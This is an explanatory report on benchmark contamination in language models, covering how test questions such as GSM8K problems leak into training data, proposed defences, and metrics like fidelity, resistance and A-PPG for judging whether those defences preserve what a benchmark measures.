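# Whether defences against benchmark contamination can work without changing what the benchmark measures

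## What is benchmark contamination, and what defences have been proposed?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure how good an AI model is at something. This report concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. Benchmark contamination occurs when that training text includes the test questions, their answers or close variants of them. A contaminated model can score higher by recalling answers, when the test is meant to measure whether it can work them out. A defence, which researchers usually call a mitigation strategy, is any procedure for keeping contamination from raising the score.

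Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, all written by people, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 problems for training models and 1,319 for testing them.

*DRPO* (2025), a paper on making models reason more briefly, reprints one of the test problems: "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber ..." Half of 2 is 1, so the answer is 3. To score a model, an evaluator gives it each of the 1,319 problems, lets it write out a solution, and compares the final number with the answer key. A model with 1,200 matches scores 91 percent. The evaluator does not mark the working, and Cobbe and colleagues noticed early on that some solutions reach the right number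 by flawed reasoning.

### What the score is supposed to measure

GSM8K uses specific word problems to measure a general ability, grade-school arithmetic reasoning. Researchers call this kind of ability a "construct", a term borrowed from the social sciences. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a quantity that one cannot measure directly, the way one can measure a person's height. Researchers can only infer it from the answers they collect. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct and not something else.

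*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and divides each benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, and the metric. For GSM8K, these are multi-step mathematical reasoning, short-answer word problems, and an exact match with the answer key. Contamination breaks the link between the phenomenon and the task and metric. An answer of "3" to the robe problem is evidence of arithmetic reasoning if the model halved 2 and added, but of memory if it retained the answer from training, and it scores one point either way. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92 percent on an exam, one of whom had the answer key beforehand.

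Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets a model score through something other than the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Some GSM8K problems require knowing how many days there are in a week, and memorising that fact is not contamination. Memorising the answer to a problem about how many bolts a robe takes is contamination, because the problem is meant to test whether the model can calculate it.

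GSM8K also tests a wider mix of skills than its label suggests. Its creators attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension as well as logic, and Bean and colleagues add calculation. A defence that keeps the arithmetic the same but makes the wording harder to read therefore slightly changes that mix.

### How test questions reach the training data

The simplest route into training data is web scraping. Programs that collect web pages pick up public benchmarks such as GSM8K along with everything else. Removing the original file would not be enough, because people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes. Research papers spread questions too. *DRPO* prints the robe problem with a full solution, and *TIPS* (2026), a paper on a different kind of text generator,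 prints another worked solution that ends in 3. In *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) regard some overlap as currently inevitable given the scale of web collection. They also describe leakage after release, when people's conversations with a model expose benchmark questions to it.

Developers usually filter training data by deleting passages that share a long run of characters or words with a test question, but this method misses reworded versions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, distinguish exact duplicates from semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test item but different wording. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short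 programming exercises. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, records of discussions and text generated by other models can also remain after filtering.

Test questions can also reach a model by a less obvious route, through instruction data. After initial training on general text, developers train a model further on curated collections of questions with good answers, which are largely built from earlier collections. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 83 popular datasets of this kind, which came to 430 datasets with 971 links between them. They found test questions in 19. Two datasets had directly included questions from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems, and one of them contained about 79 percent of the benchmark. A third, Caco-1.3M, drew on those two and so inherited about 38 percent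 of the benchmark, although its makers never added Omni-MATH themselves.

Such accidents can have mundane causes. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the report on a model called Soofi S, discloses one. The developers wanted paraphrased versions of the training portions of 25 benchmarks, and their software selected those portions by name. GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, has no training portion, but its publishers had released the whole exam as a single file under the default label "train", so the software included it. While Soofi S trained on the paraphrased data, its score on a subset of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, a smaller rise than on a programming benchmark over the same period, and the developers did not notice the contamination. Outsiders found the questions by reading the published dataset, and the developers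 then withdrew their GPQA results.

Training data can also contain exact copies of test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's training data, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), a report on two of NVIDIA's models, described a check of their later-stage training data against 30 benchmarks. The developers removed 20,671 samples that matched questions in 22 of the benchmarks. These samples made up only about 0.09 percent of the data, but they matched 1,808 test questions.

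Developers can also train on a benchmark deliberately. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls this benchmark-specific training and analyses it as a form of election rigging, with the tests in a combined ranking as voters and the models as candidates. Cheng and colleagues think the practice is fairly rare in industry, since developers want models that generalise, and more common among academics who need a contaminated model for an experiment. Intent is hard to establish from outside and does not affect how informative the score is. Models can also become fitted to a benchmark without training on its questions. Bean and colleagues point out that years of choosing techniques by their results on one popular benchmark can have this effect, which is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it.

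### Why old benchmarks are worth rescuing

Replacing a contaminated benchmark with a new one is sometimes the right response, but good questions are expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* that GPQA's 448 questions cost more than $120,000, or roughly $270 each. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a later collection of very hard questions from many fields, set aside $500,000 for theirs. Even questions this expensive can leak within months of publication. Sun and colleagues also argue that some older benchmarks, including GSM8K, are good and reflect the questions people really ask in their fields.

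A new benchmark also starts a new scale, so its scores cannot be compared directly with older ones. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, in what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model trained in the ordinary way on GSM8K would need about 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to solve 80 percent of the test problems. In 2026 *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* reported that Soofi S solved 86.1 percent with about 30 billion parameters, more than 300,000 times fewer than the forecast. This comparison is possible only because the test stayed the same for five years, and any leak of the answers in that time makes it less informative. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores. A defence that removed that contribution without changing the scale would keep the older results useful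 as a baseline.

### Five families of defence

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model has memorised the robe problem. The evaluator could put it in other forms:

- Reworded: "Sewing one gown uses two rolls of blue cloth, plus white cloth equal to half the blue. What is the total number of rolls?" The answer is still 3.
- With new numbers: "A robe takes 8 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber", followed by the original question. The answer is now 12.
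- Replaced by a new problem of the same kind: "A loaf needs 6 cups of flour and a third as much milk. How many cups is that altogether?" The answer is 8.

A model that has memorised the answer "3" still gets the gown version right but fails the other two. A model that has memorised the procedure, halve and then add, would also get the version with new numbers right. Each change can also disturb the measurement. Replacing 2 with 8 seems harmless, but replacing it with 7 gives 3.5 bolts of white fibre, which makes it a problem about fractions. It is unclear whether the loaf version is exactly as hard for a given model as the robe version.

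The largest group of defences rewrites existing questions. These defences aim to give the model text it has not seen while testing the same ability. Sun and colleagues collected twenty such procedures. Most preserve the question's meaning. They replace words with synonyms, rearrange the syntax, insert an irrelevant sentence, translate the question into Chinese or French, translate it into another language and back, or shuffle the options of a multiple-choice item. A few change the meaning, for instance by having another language model write a new question in the style of the old one. Cheng and colleagues describe a related technique that turns a question into a small computer program, which can then generate any number of variants.

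Other researchers write new questions that did not exist when the model was trained. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench refresh their questions on a schedule, using recent material. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a general move from static to dynamic benchmarks and criticise the lack of standard criteria for judging the dynamic ones. One obvious criterion, which Cheng and colleagues raise, is that difficulty should stay the same from one edition to the next, since otherwise a falling score might only mean that the questions got harder.

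An older defence is secrecy. The benchmark's owners keep some questions unpublished and run the tests on these themselves, or they publish the questions in encrypted form, restrict access, and forbid derivative datasets. In a newer variant, they publish the questions but limit the score a model can reach without training on the answer key. For the robe problem, the publisher could toss a coin to decide whether the key reads 3 or 4, then tell the model to find the total and add either 0 or 1, as it likes. A model that can do the arithmetic will be right about half the time. This does not prevent a leak, but a score well above 50 percent across many such questions is a sign that the model trained on the key.

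Another defence, inference-time decontamination, leaves the questions unchanged and alters how a model processes or generates text during the test, so that it relies less on memorised answers. The hope is that a contaminated model, shown the robe problem verbatim, will answer as if it had never seen the problem. Cheng and colleagues list this approach among the preventive measures, and name unlearning, which removes particular material from a trained model, as a direction for future work.

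The last family of defences tries to even out differences in how well models are prepared for a benchmark. Under "train-before-test", an evaluator gives every model the same practice on the type of task before testing it, so that a model with a head start loses most of its relative advantage. The original version needs a supply of training problems; *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version that doesn't. The score then measures what a model can do after equal practice, rather than what it can do as released. That may be the better measure for ranking models, but it changes what is measured when tracking one model's ability over the years.

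### The central difficulty

Sun and colleagues judge a rewritten benchmark on two metrics: fidelity, which is how closely its results track the original's, and resistance, which is how little a model gains from having seen the original. They use both because a benchmark can do well on one and fail on the other. If GSM8K were left unchanged, it would measure whatever it measured before, but a model that had memorised its 1,319 answers would still benefit from them. Replacing it with a history quiz, an extreme case they consider, would make those answers useless, but the score would no longer measure arithmetic.

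The gown, the robe with 8 bolts and the loaf all lie somewhere between those extremes. Two problems test the same ability because of what they have in common, which is also what a model can carry over from one to the other. Interventions in the model avoid this difficulty because they keep the questions, but a similar difficulty arises inside the model, where a remembered answer may be hard to distinguish from a remembered method for halving and adding.

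## How can one test whether a defence works and leaves the measurement unchanged?

To test a defence, an experimenter needs to know what a model would have scored without contamination. Nobody knows this for most released models, so researchers contaminate a model themselves. They take a model that shows no sign of having seen the benchmark, record its answers, train it on the test questions and record its answers again. This gives them a clean and a contaminated version of the same model, with a known difference between them. If the defence rewrites or replaces questions, both versions can also take the updated benchmark.

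There are then four sets of results, one for each model on each version of the benchmark. Tests of a defence differ in which sets they compare and whether they compare total scores or scores on individual questions.

### Comparing total scores

The loosest test, accuracy drop, uses only the contaminated model. A defence passes if that model scores lower on the updated benchmark than on the original. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) judged their method this way in *Inference-Time Decontamination*. They trained Meta's Llama 2 on half of GSM8K's test questions. GPT-4 then rewrote the questions a detector had flagged as leaked, changing the story but keeping the numbers and calculations. Accuracy on the leaked half fell from 40.1 to 30.9 percent, a relative reduction of 22.9 percent.

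However, the same model scored only 18.6 percent on the half it had not seen, and the researchers had split the questions so that Llama 2 originally did equally well on both halves. The leak therefore added about 21.5 points, and the rewriting removed less than half of that, 9.2 points. Even when GPT-4 rewrote every leaked question, the score fell only to 28.8 percent.

A defence can also lower a score by more than contamination raised it. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) simulated contamination in a GPT-3 model by using the test question itself as the example in the prompt. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the model scored 92 percent with that example and 90 percent with an unrelated one. When the researchers reworded the test questions, it scored 75 percent. Anyone judging the defence by accuracy drop would count the full 17-point fall as success, though contamination had raised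 the score by at most 2 points.

Without a score known to be free of contamination, nobody can tell whether a defence lowered scores by removing the benefit of contamination or by making the questions harder. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to rewrite questions from four benchmarks. Some versions added a wrong option, or context that was on topic but did not help with the answer. Six well-known models scored lower on the rewritten questions, which the researchers took to imply potential contamination. They may be right, but adding a wrong option can also make a question harder for a model that has never seen the original.

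Accuracy matching compares the contaminated model's score on the updated benchmark with the clean model's score on the original, and a defence passes if the two are about equal. By this test, the rewording in *CLEAN-EVAL* worked well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, where it lowered the contaminated model's score from 73.7 to 57.0 percent, close to the clean model's 59.0. It worked badly on GSM8K, where the score fell from 64.3 to 50.7 percent, still far above the clean model's 12.3. The researchers suspect that the clean model scored low partly because it did not write out its reasoning, so that score may have been a poor reference.

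Researchers still judge defences by total scores. The defence in *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) is meant to make a contaminated model's overall performance approximately equal to an ideal clean model's. *JudgeAgent* (2025) uses a related test for newly generated questions. It compares models' total scores before and after training on the old questions, and treats a small difference as resilience to contamination. This shows whether the leak helps on the new questions, but not whether the new questions measure what the old ones did.

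Comparing total scores can mislead because two equal scores can come from solving different questions. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the solved questions can differ in the parallel case of a model before and after compression. If each version solves 60 percent of the questions, the share that both solve can range from 20 to 60 percent. At 20 percent, there is no question that both fail, so the two versions get the same result on only a fifth of the benchmark despite their identical scores.

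### Comparing results question by question

Sun and colleagues designed fidelity and resistance to close this gap. They record each set of results as an evaluation vector, a list with a 1 for every question the model gets right and a 0 for every question it gets wrong. Three of these vectors matter:

- *a*: the clean model on the original benchmark
- *b*: the clean model on the updated benchmark
- *c*: the contaminated model on the updated benchmark

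The distance between two vectors is the share of questions on which they differ, known as the normalised Hamming distance:

H(*x*, *y*) = (number of questions where *x* and *y* differ) / (number of questions)

The two metrics are then:

Fidelity = 1 − H(*a*, *b*)

Resistance = 1 − H(*b*, *c*)

Fidelity uses only the clean model, so contamination cannot affect it, and it falls when the update changes one of that model's results. Resistance uses only the updated benchmark, and it falls when training on the original questions changes a result there.

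Here is an invented benchmark of ten questions. Suppose the contaminated model has memorised all ten originals, and so scores 100 percent on them.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: clean model, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| *b*: clean model, updated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
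| *c*: contaminated model, updated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The update lowers the contaminated model's score from 1.0 to 0.6, the clean model's score on the original benchmark, so the defence succeeds perfectly by accuracy matching. But the update changed the clean model's result on questions 5, 6, 7 and 8, so fidelity is 0.6. Contamination changed the result on questions 8 and 9, so resistance is 0.8. If questions 5 and 6 originally tested fractions and the update replaced the fractions with long sentences, the benchmark could now test a different mix of skills, and the total score would not show this.

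What an evaluator ultimately wants is for *c* to match *a*: the contaminated model, on the updated benchmark, should get the results that the clean model got on the original. High values of both metrics guarantee this. If *a* and *c* differ on some question, then *b* must differ from at least one of them there. The mismatches between *a* and *c* therefore cannot outnumber the other two sets of mismatches combined. This is the triangle inequality, and it gives:

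Agreement between *a* and *c* ≥ fidelity + resistance − 1

A defence with fidelity and resistance both at 0.95 restores at least 90 percent of the results. With both at 0.8, the guaranteed minimum is 60 percent. In the ten-question example, the guaranteed minimum is 40 percent and the actual agreement is 60 percent.

Comparing *a* with *c* directly can hide errors that cancel out. On question 8, the clean model failed the original and solved the updated version, and contamination then turned that success back into a failure. The question looks restored in a direct comparison, although the update and the contamination each changed the result. These errors may not cancel for another model.

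### What fidelity and resistance can miss

If contamination is so severe, and the defence so weak, that the contaminated model gets every updated question right, then *c* is all ones and agrees with *b* only where the clean model was right. Resistance therefore equals the clean model's accuracy on the updated benchmark. A defence that did nothing would get 0.95 if that accuracy were 95 percent and 0.2 if it were 20 percent.

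Easy benchmarks therefore look resistant. To allow for this, Sun and colleagues compare every updated benchmark with the unmodified one, using the same models. When contamination is mild, the unmodified version of ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, already has a resistance of 0.923. For RepliQA, a set of questions about invented documents, the figure is 0.709. Comparing against these baselines mostly corrects for the problem, as long as the update doesn't change the difficulty. If the questions become easier for the clean model, resistance can rise even if the contaminated model relies on memory as much as before.

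Fidelity has a similar weakness, because some agreement arises by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper about image recognition, gives the formula. Two observers with accuracies *m* and *p* and unrelated errors agree on a share *mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*) of the items. If both are 95 percent accurate, that share is 0.905. Fidelity would therefore stay high for a strong enough model even if the benchmark were replaced with one that measures something else. For example, if a model scores 95 percent on both GSM8K and a history quiz of the same length, swapping one for the other would give a fidelity of about 0.9.

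A standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the ten-question example, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The fidelity of 0.6 becomes a kappa of 0.17, and the resistance of 0.8 becomes 0.58. These values seem to describe more fairly how much the update disturbed the benchmark. However, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa is undefined when both accuracies are perfect, and exactly zero when only one is. For resistance, zero seems right when contamination lifts a model from 60 to 100 percent, but absurd when it lifts a model from 99 to 100. It is probably best to report both kappa and the raw figure.

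For benchmarks that give partial credit, Sun and colleagues suggest replacing Hamming distance with the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. As a measure of resistance, this can miss the effect of contamination, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. If contamination raised every question's score by 0.2, resistance would still be a perfect 1.

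Broken questions also raise resistance. Suppose an update changes the robe problem from 2 bolts of blue fiber to 8, and the new answer key says 10 when the correct total is 12. The clean and contaminated models both answer 12, the evaluator marks both wrong, and the question counts as resistant. If a tenth of a benchmark breaks like this, and resistance on the rest is 0.70, the overall figure is 0.73. Such errors occur in practice. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues had people check 1,800 of their rewritten questions, 97 percent still had correct answers.

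Fidelity detects a broken question only if the clean model could solve the original, so it can miss many broken questions when a weak model is tested on a hard benchmark. If an update made every question impossible, resistance would be 1, since both models would fail everything, and fidelity would be the share of original questions that the clean model failed. Yi-1.5-34B, one of the models that Sun and colleagues tested, gained 92.9 percentage points on RepliQA from intensive contamination, so it can have solved at most 7.1 percent of the questions beforehand. For this model, an impossible version of RepliQA would have perfect resistance and a fidelity of at least 0.929. This is a reason for caution about the Chinese translation of RepliQA, which scored above 0.95 on both metrics.

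Resistance also falls when a model loses correct answers. Each lost answer lowers it as much as a gained one, even though losing an answer gives the model no unfair advantage. Mild contamination with GSM8K raised the accuracy of Falcon3-10B, another model in the experiment, by just 0.8 points, but the model then correctly answered only 89.3 percent of the questions it had got right before. Some of these changes may come from the extra training itself rather than from memorised questions. Chai and colleagues control for this by giving their clean model the same amount of additional training on general data, without the benchmark items.

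Sun and colleagues stress that a low fidelity score means the modified benchmark deviates from the original, not necessarily that it is poor. Their metric is based on the assumption that the original is good, so correcting a wrong answer key in GSM8K would lower fidelity while improving the test. The score also doesn't show what kind of change occurred. In the ten-question example, the clean model lost two questions and gained two. If it had lost four and gained none, fidelity would still be 0.6, but the obvious explanation would be that the questions had become harder. It would help if researchers published losses and gains separately.

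### From single answers to solve probabilities

All of these tests give a question a single mark, right or wrong. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may get the robe problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, August 2026) therefore replaces the mark with a solve probability, the chance that one sampled answer to the question is correct. The estimate is the fraction of 50 sampled answers that are correct, so 35 correct answers give 0.7.

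They developed their metrics for inference-time decontamination, which leaves the questions unchanged. For each question *q*, they calculate a gap:

Δ(*q*) = (solve probability of the contaminated model with the defence) − (solve probability of the clean model)

A positive gap means the defended model still scores higher than a clean model would. A negative gap means the defence has suppressed real ability along with the memory. Suppose a clean model solves each of two questions with probability 0.5, and the defended model solves one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Both models average 0.5, so accuracy matching shows a gap of zero even though the defence has not restored the clean success rate on either question.

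The remedy is to take absolute values before averaging. The result is the Aggregate of Per-question Probability Gaps, or A-PPG. For a benchmark of *N* questions:

A-PPG = (1/*N*) × Σ |Δ(*q*)|, summed over all questions

In the example with two questions, A-PPG is 0.3. It is zero only if the defence restores every question exactly. If *L* is the leftover inflation and *C* is the collateral damage, each summed over the questions where it occurs and divided by *N*, then A-PPG is *L* + *C*, while the gap between the average scores is |*L* − *C*|. For one defence that Hou and colleagues tested on GSM8K, *L* was 0.104 and *C* was 0.084, so the averages differed by 0.021 while A-PPG was 0.188.

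A-PPG can still be gamed, for much the same reason as fidelity. The clean model in this experiment was a version of Llama 2 that failed every attempt at nearly a quarter of the GSM8K questions and rarely solved many others. Hou and colleagues considered a trivial defence that makes the model fail every question. Its gap on each question is the clean model's probability of solving it, so its A-PPG is the clean model's average, 0.219. That is better than no defence at all (0.379) and two of the four real defences in the comparison.

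To prevent this, they group questions by how often the clean model solves them, average the gaps within each group, and then average across groups. The stratified version, SA-PPG, is:

SA-PPG = (1/*G*) × Σ (average of |Δ(*q*)| within group *g*), summed over the *G* groups that contain any questions

They use 50 groups of equal width, so questions that the clean model never solves all fall into one group, which counts no more than any other. The trivial defence now does badly in every group where the clean model does well. Its gap runs from 0 in the lowest group to about 1 in the highest, and its SA-PPG is 0.490, the worst in the comparison.

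Grouping the GSM8K questions puts so many in the lowest group that the others average only about 20 each. A handful of unusual questions in a small group can then move the result as much as hundreds in a large one. SA-PPG measures how well a defence works across all levels of difficulty. A reader who wants to know how far off the defence is on a typical benchmark item still needs A-PPG, along with *L* and *C*.

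### What sampling noise implies for fidelity

Hou and colleagues also measured how much their readings vary when nothing has changed. They took two independent batches of one clean model's answers to the same questions. The average difference between the two readings was 0.190 with one answer per question in each batch, and 0.041 with 50.

For marks of 0 and 1, the average difference is the Hamming distance. So if someone had measured fidelity on this model with one sampled answer per question, a defence that changed nothing would have scored about 0.81. A larger benchmark would not help, because the shortfall from 1 is a bias that shrinks only if one samples more answers to each question. With 1,319 questions, the random error in that 0.81 is only about one percentage point.

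The size of the bias depends on the model. If a model solves a question with probability *p*, two independent answers get different marks with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero for questions the model always or never solves, and 0.5 for questions it solves half the time. A stronger model that reliably solves most of GSM8K would have a higher ceiling than 0.81. Experimenters can find the ceiling for their own model by running it twice on the original benchmark, which takes little compute compared with the rest of the experiment.

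Noise can even reverse the result for resistance. Suppose a clean model solves an updated question with probability 0.8. If contamination has no effect, single answers from the clean and contaminated models agree 68 percent of the time. If contamination makes the model certain of the correct answer, they agree 80 percent of the time. Memorisation therefore raises measured resistance, because it removes some of the randomness. If the clean model solves a question half the time, expected agreement is 50 percent whatever contamination does, so whether a single pair of answers agrees gives no information about contamination's effect.

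The obvious fix is to use solve probabilities in fidelity and resistance in place of ones and zeros, with the average absolute difference as the distance. The triangle inequality still holds, so the guarantee about restoration does too. Estimating the probabilities takes repeated answers to each question, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives general support for collecting them. Wang compared pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the noise from sampling answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated answers makes small differences much easier to detect. Fixing the random seed or lowering the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, would remove the randomness with less computation. Wang considers this brittle because it works only on the exact same model, so it is poorly suited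 to resistance, which compares two different models.

Sun and colleagues avoid sampling noise on their three multiple-choice benchmarks by taking whichever option the model gives the highest probability, which is the same every time. But trivial changes to a question can still flip the result. One of their updates only adds an irrelevant web address before the question, yet it lowered fidelity to between 0.92 and 0.95 on the multiple-choice benchmarks, and to 0.885 on GSM8K, where the models write out their solutions. The address is unlikely to have changed which ability the questions test. More likely, the models were close to undecided on some questions, and a small change to the text was enough to alter their answers. A fidelity of around 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a rewrite has changed what the benchmark measures, and a difference of two or three points between rewrites may mean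 nothing.

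## What happened when twenty ways of rewriting questions were tested?

Sun and colleagues devised the fidelity and resistance metrics for an experiment they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They trained ten seemingly uncontaminated models on the questions of five benchmarks and measured how well twenty rewriting strategies countered the effect. They concluded that no strategy does well on both metrics. Their tables largely support this, but models differ greatly in ways the averages don't show, and one benchmark at first looks like an exception.

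### Making contaminated models

The experiment needed models that had not already seen the questions, so Sun and colleagues ran three detectors on 14 candidates:

- One measures how surprising a model finds the least expected words in a question. If even these are unsurprising, the model has probably seen the text.
- One compares the published order of the questions with shuffled orders. A model has little reason to find the published order more likely unless it trained on the file.
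- One hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Knowledge can explain a correct answer, but reproducing the wording of a wrong one suggests memory.

The researchers excluded four models that failed a contamination test on at least one benchmark. The other ten have between 3 and 34 billion parameters and come from Meta, Alibaba, Microsoft and several other developers. The tests look for traces of the original text, so a model trained on reworded copies might still pass. The researchers ran only two of the three tests on GSM8K, because its questions have no answer options to hide.

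The five benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (1,172 questions), a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions from 20 subjects, TruthfulQA (817 questions that test whether models give truthful answers), the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, and 1,000 questions from RepliQA.

Sun and colleagues contaminated every model with every benchmark in two ways. In the mild recipe, meant to imitate a careless leak, they mixed three copies of the test data with 20,000 samples of ordinary instruction data and trained for one epoch, or a single pass through the mixture. In the intensive recipe, meant to imitate deliberate cheating, they trained on the test data alone for three epochs. A model sees each test question three times in both recipes, so only the dilution differs. Even the mild recipe is strong, because GSM8K problems make up about a sixth of the mixture, whereas the leaked samples that NVIDIA found in its later-stage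 training data made up about 0.09 percent.

Contamination raised accuracy in every case, but by very different amounts. Averaged over the ten models, intensive contamination added about 9 points on MMLU, 11 on ARC, 18 on GSM8K, 30 on TruthfulQA and 38 on RepliQA. On RepliQA, Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points and Falcon3-10B only 1.9. With a model like Falcon3-10B, there is almost no gain for a defence to remove, so the defence shows high resistance whatever the evaluator does to the questions.

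Two further checks tested whether the training had damaged the models. In most cases, the models kept over 90 percent of their earlier correct answers and predicted ordinary text about as well as before. There were exceptions, such as Llama-3.1-8B, whose perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 9.23 to 15.06 after intensive training on RepliQA.

Under mild contamination, the models' results changed on 25.2 percent of the unmodified GSM8K problems, while accuracy rose by 11.5 points. The models must therefore have gone from wrong to right on about 18 percent of the problems and from right to wrong on about 7 percent. By the same calculation, intensive contamination produced gains on about 22 percent and losses on about 4 percent. Because losses shrank as gains grew, GSM8K's resistance barely falls when contamination becomes more severe, from 0.748 to 0.737. There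 is no obvious reason why rewording a question would prevent the losses.

Some of the GSM8K gains may not come from memory either. The evaluators cut off answers at 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) and looked for the final number after a marker that GSM8K's solutions use. If the training items included those solutions, a model could learn to keep its answers short and use the marker, which would help it equally on rewritten problems.

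### The strategies

GPT-4o produced all the rewrites. Sun and colleagues show each strategy on one ARC question, "Which statement best describes the effect of the Sun on the oceans?" The correct option is that the Sun influences the formation of waves. Eleven of the strategies make a single kind of edit that is supposed to preserve the meaning:

| Strategy | Effect on the Sun question |
|---|---|
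| Irrelevant context | A web address comes before the question |
| Relevant context | Two sentences about dawn over the sea come first |
| Syntactic modification | The question now ends with "which statement?" |
| Synonym replacement | "describes the effect" becomes "outlines the impact" |
| Typographical errors | "describes" becomes "descibes" |
| Translation into Chinese | Question and options are in Chinese |
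| Translation into French | Question and options are in French |
| Back-translation | The text goes into Chinese and back into English |
| Reworded options | "formation of waves" becomes "generation of waves" |
| Extra wrong options | New options include "The Sun generates tides directly" |
| Shuffled options | The correct answer moves from A to B |

Five more strategies combine these edits. Three of them reconstruct methods from earlier papers:

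- Clean-Eval changes the syntax, replaces words with synonyms and translates the text back and forth.
- ITD, named after *Inference-Time Decontamination*, rewrites the question despite its name. It adds relevant context, changes syntax and vocabulary, and rewords the options.
- MPA, short for meta probing agents, does everything ITD does, then adds wrong options and shuffles them.

Sun and colleagues devised the other two by combining parts of MPA with translation into Chinese.

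The last four strategies deliberately change the meaning. GPT-4o writes a new question based on the old one and supplies the answer. "Mimicking" keeps the style but changes the subject, so the Sun question becomes one about the Moon and the tides. "Remember-understand extension" asks for related facts, such as how the Sun drives ocean circulation. "Application extension" asks how to model the effect of sunlight on currents, and "analysis extension" asks how sunlight and temperature differences interact to affect the climate. These strategies need questions about clearly defined things, so Sun and colleagues used them only on ARC and MMLU.

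### What the earlier papers had claimed

The papers introducing Clean-Eval, ITD and MPA all reported favourable results, but they judged the methods by total scores. *CLEAN-EVAL* reported that its method "substantially restores" a contaminated model's true results across 20 benchmarks. It judged this by accuracy matching, and even by that standard the evidence was mixed. After training on the test questions, Llama 2 scored 100 percent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Rewriting the questions lowered this to 78.7 percent, near the 74.3 percent scored by a clean version trained on other questions. On AG News, which asks a model to sort news stories by topic, the contaminated model still scored 51.3 percent after rewriting, close to its original 54.0 and far above the clean version's 31.7. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, rewriting lowered the score too far,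 from 99.3 to 67.9 percent, when the clean version scored 80.5.

*CLEAN-EVAL* also reported that 100 percent of its processed questions kept their meaning. The procedure guaranteed this figure, because whenever a language model judged that a rewrite had changed the meaning, the researchers restored the original question, which the contaminated model had memorised.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues claimed that ITD reduced inflated accuracy by 19.0 percent on MMLU. Like their GSM8K figure, this is a relative fall in the contaminated model's score, so it does not show that the score returned to the clean level. They rewrote only the questions a detector had flagged, while Sun and colleagues rewrote all of them.

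Zhu, Wang and colleagues had a wider aim with MPA. They drew on psychometrics, the science of mental testing, to generate questions that test language understanding, problem solving and domain knowledge. They judged the method by how far accuracy dropped. Because MPA deliberately varies what a question tests, one would not expect it to have high fidelity.

### The results

On MMLU, the strategies compare as follows:

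| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Irrelevant context | 0.948 | 0.885 | 0.860 |
| Synonym replacement | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Clean-Eval | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
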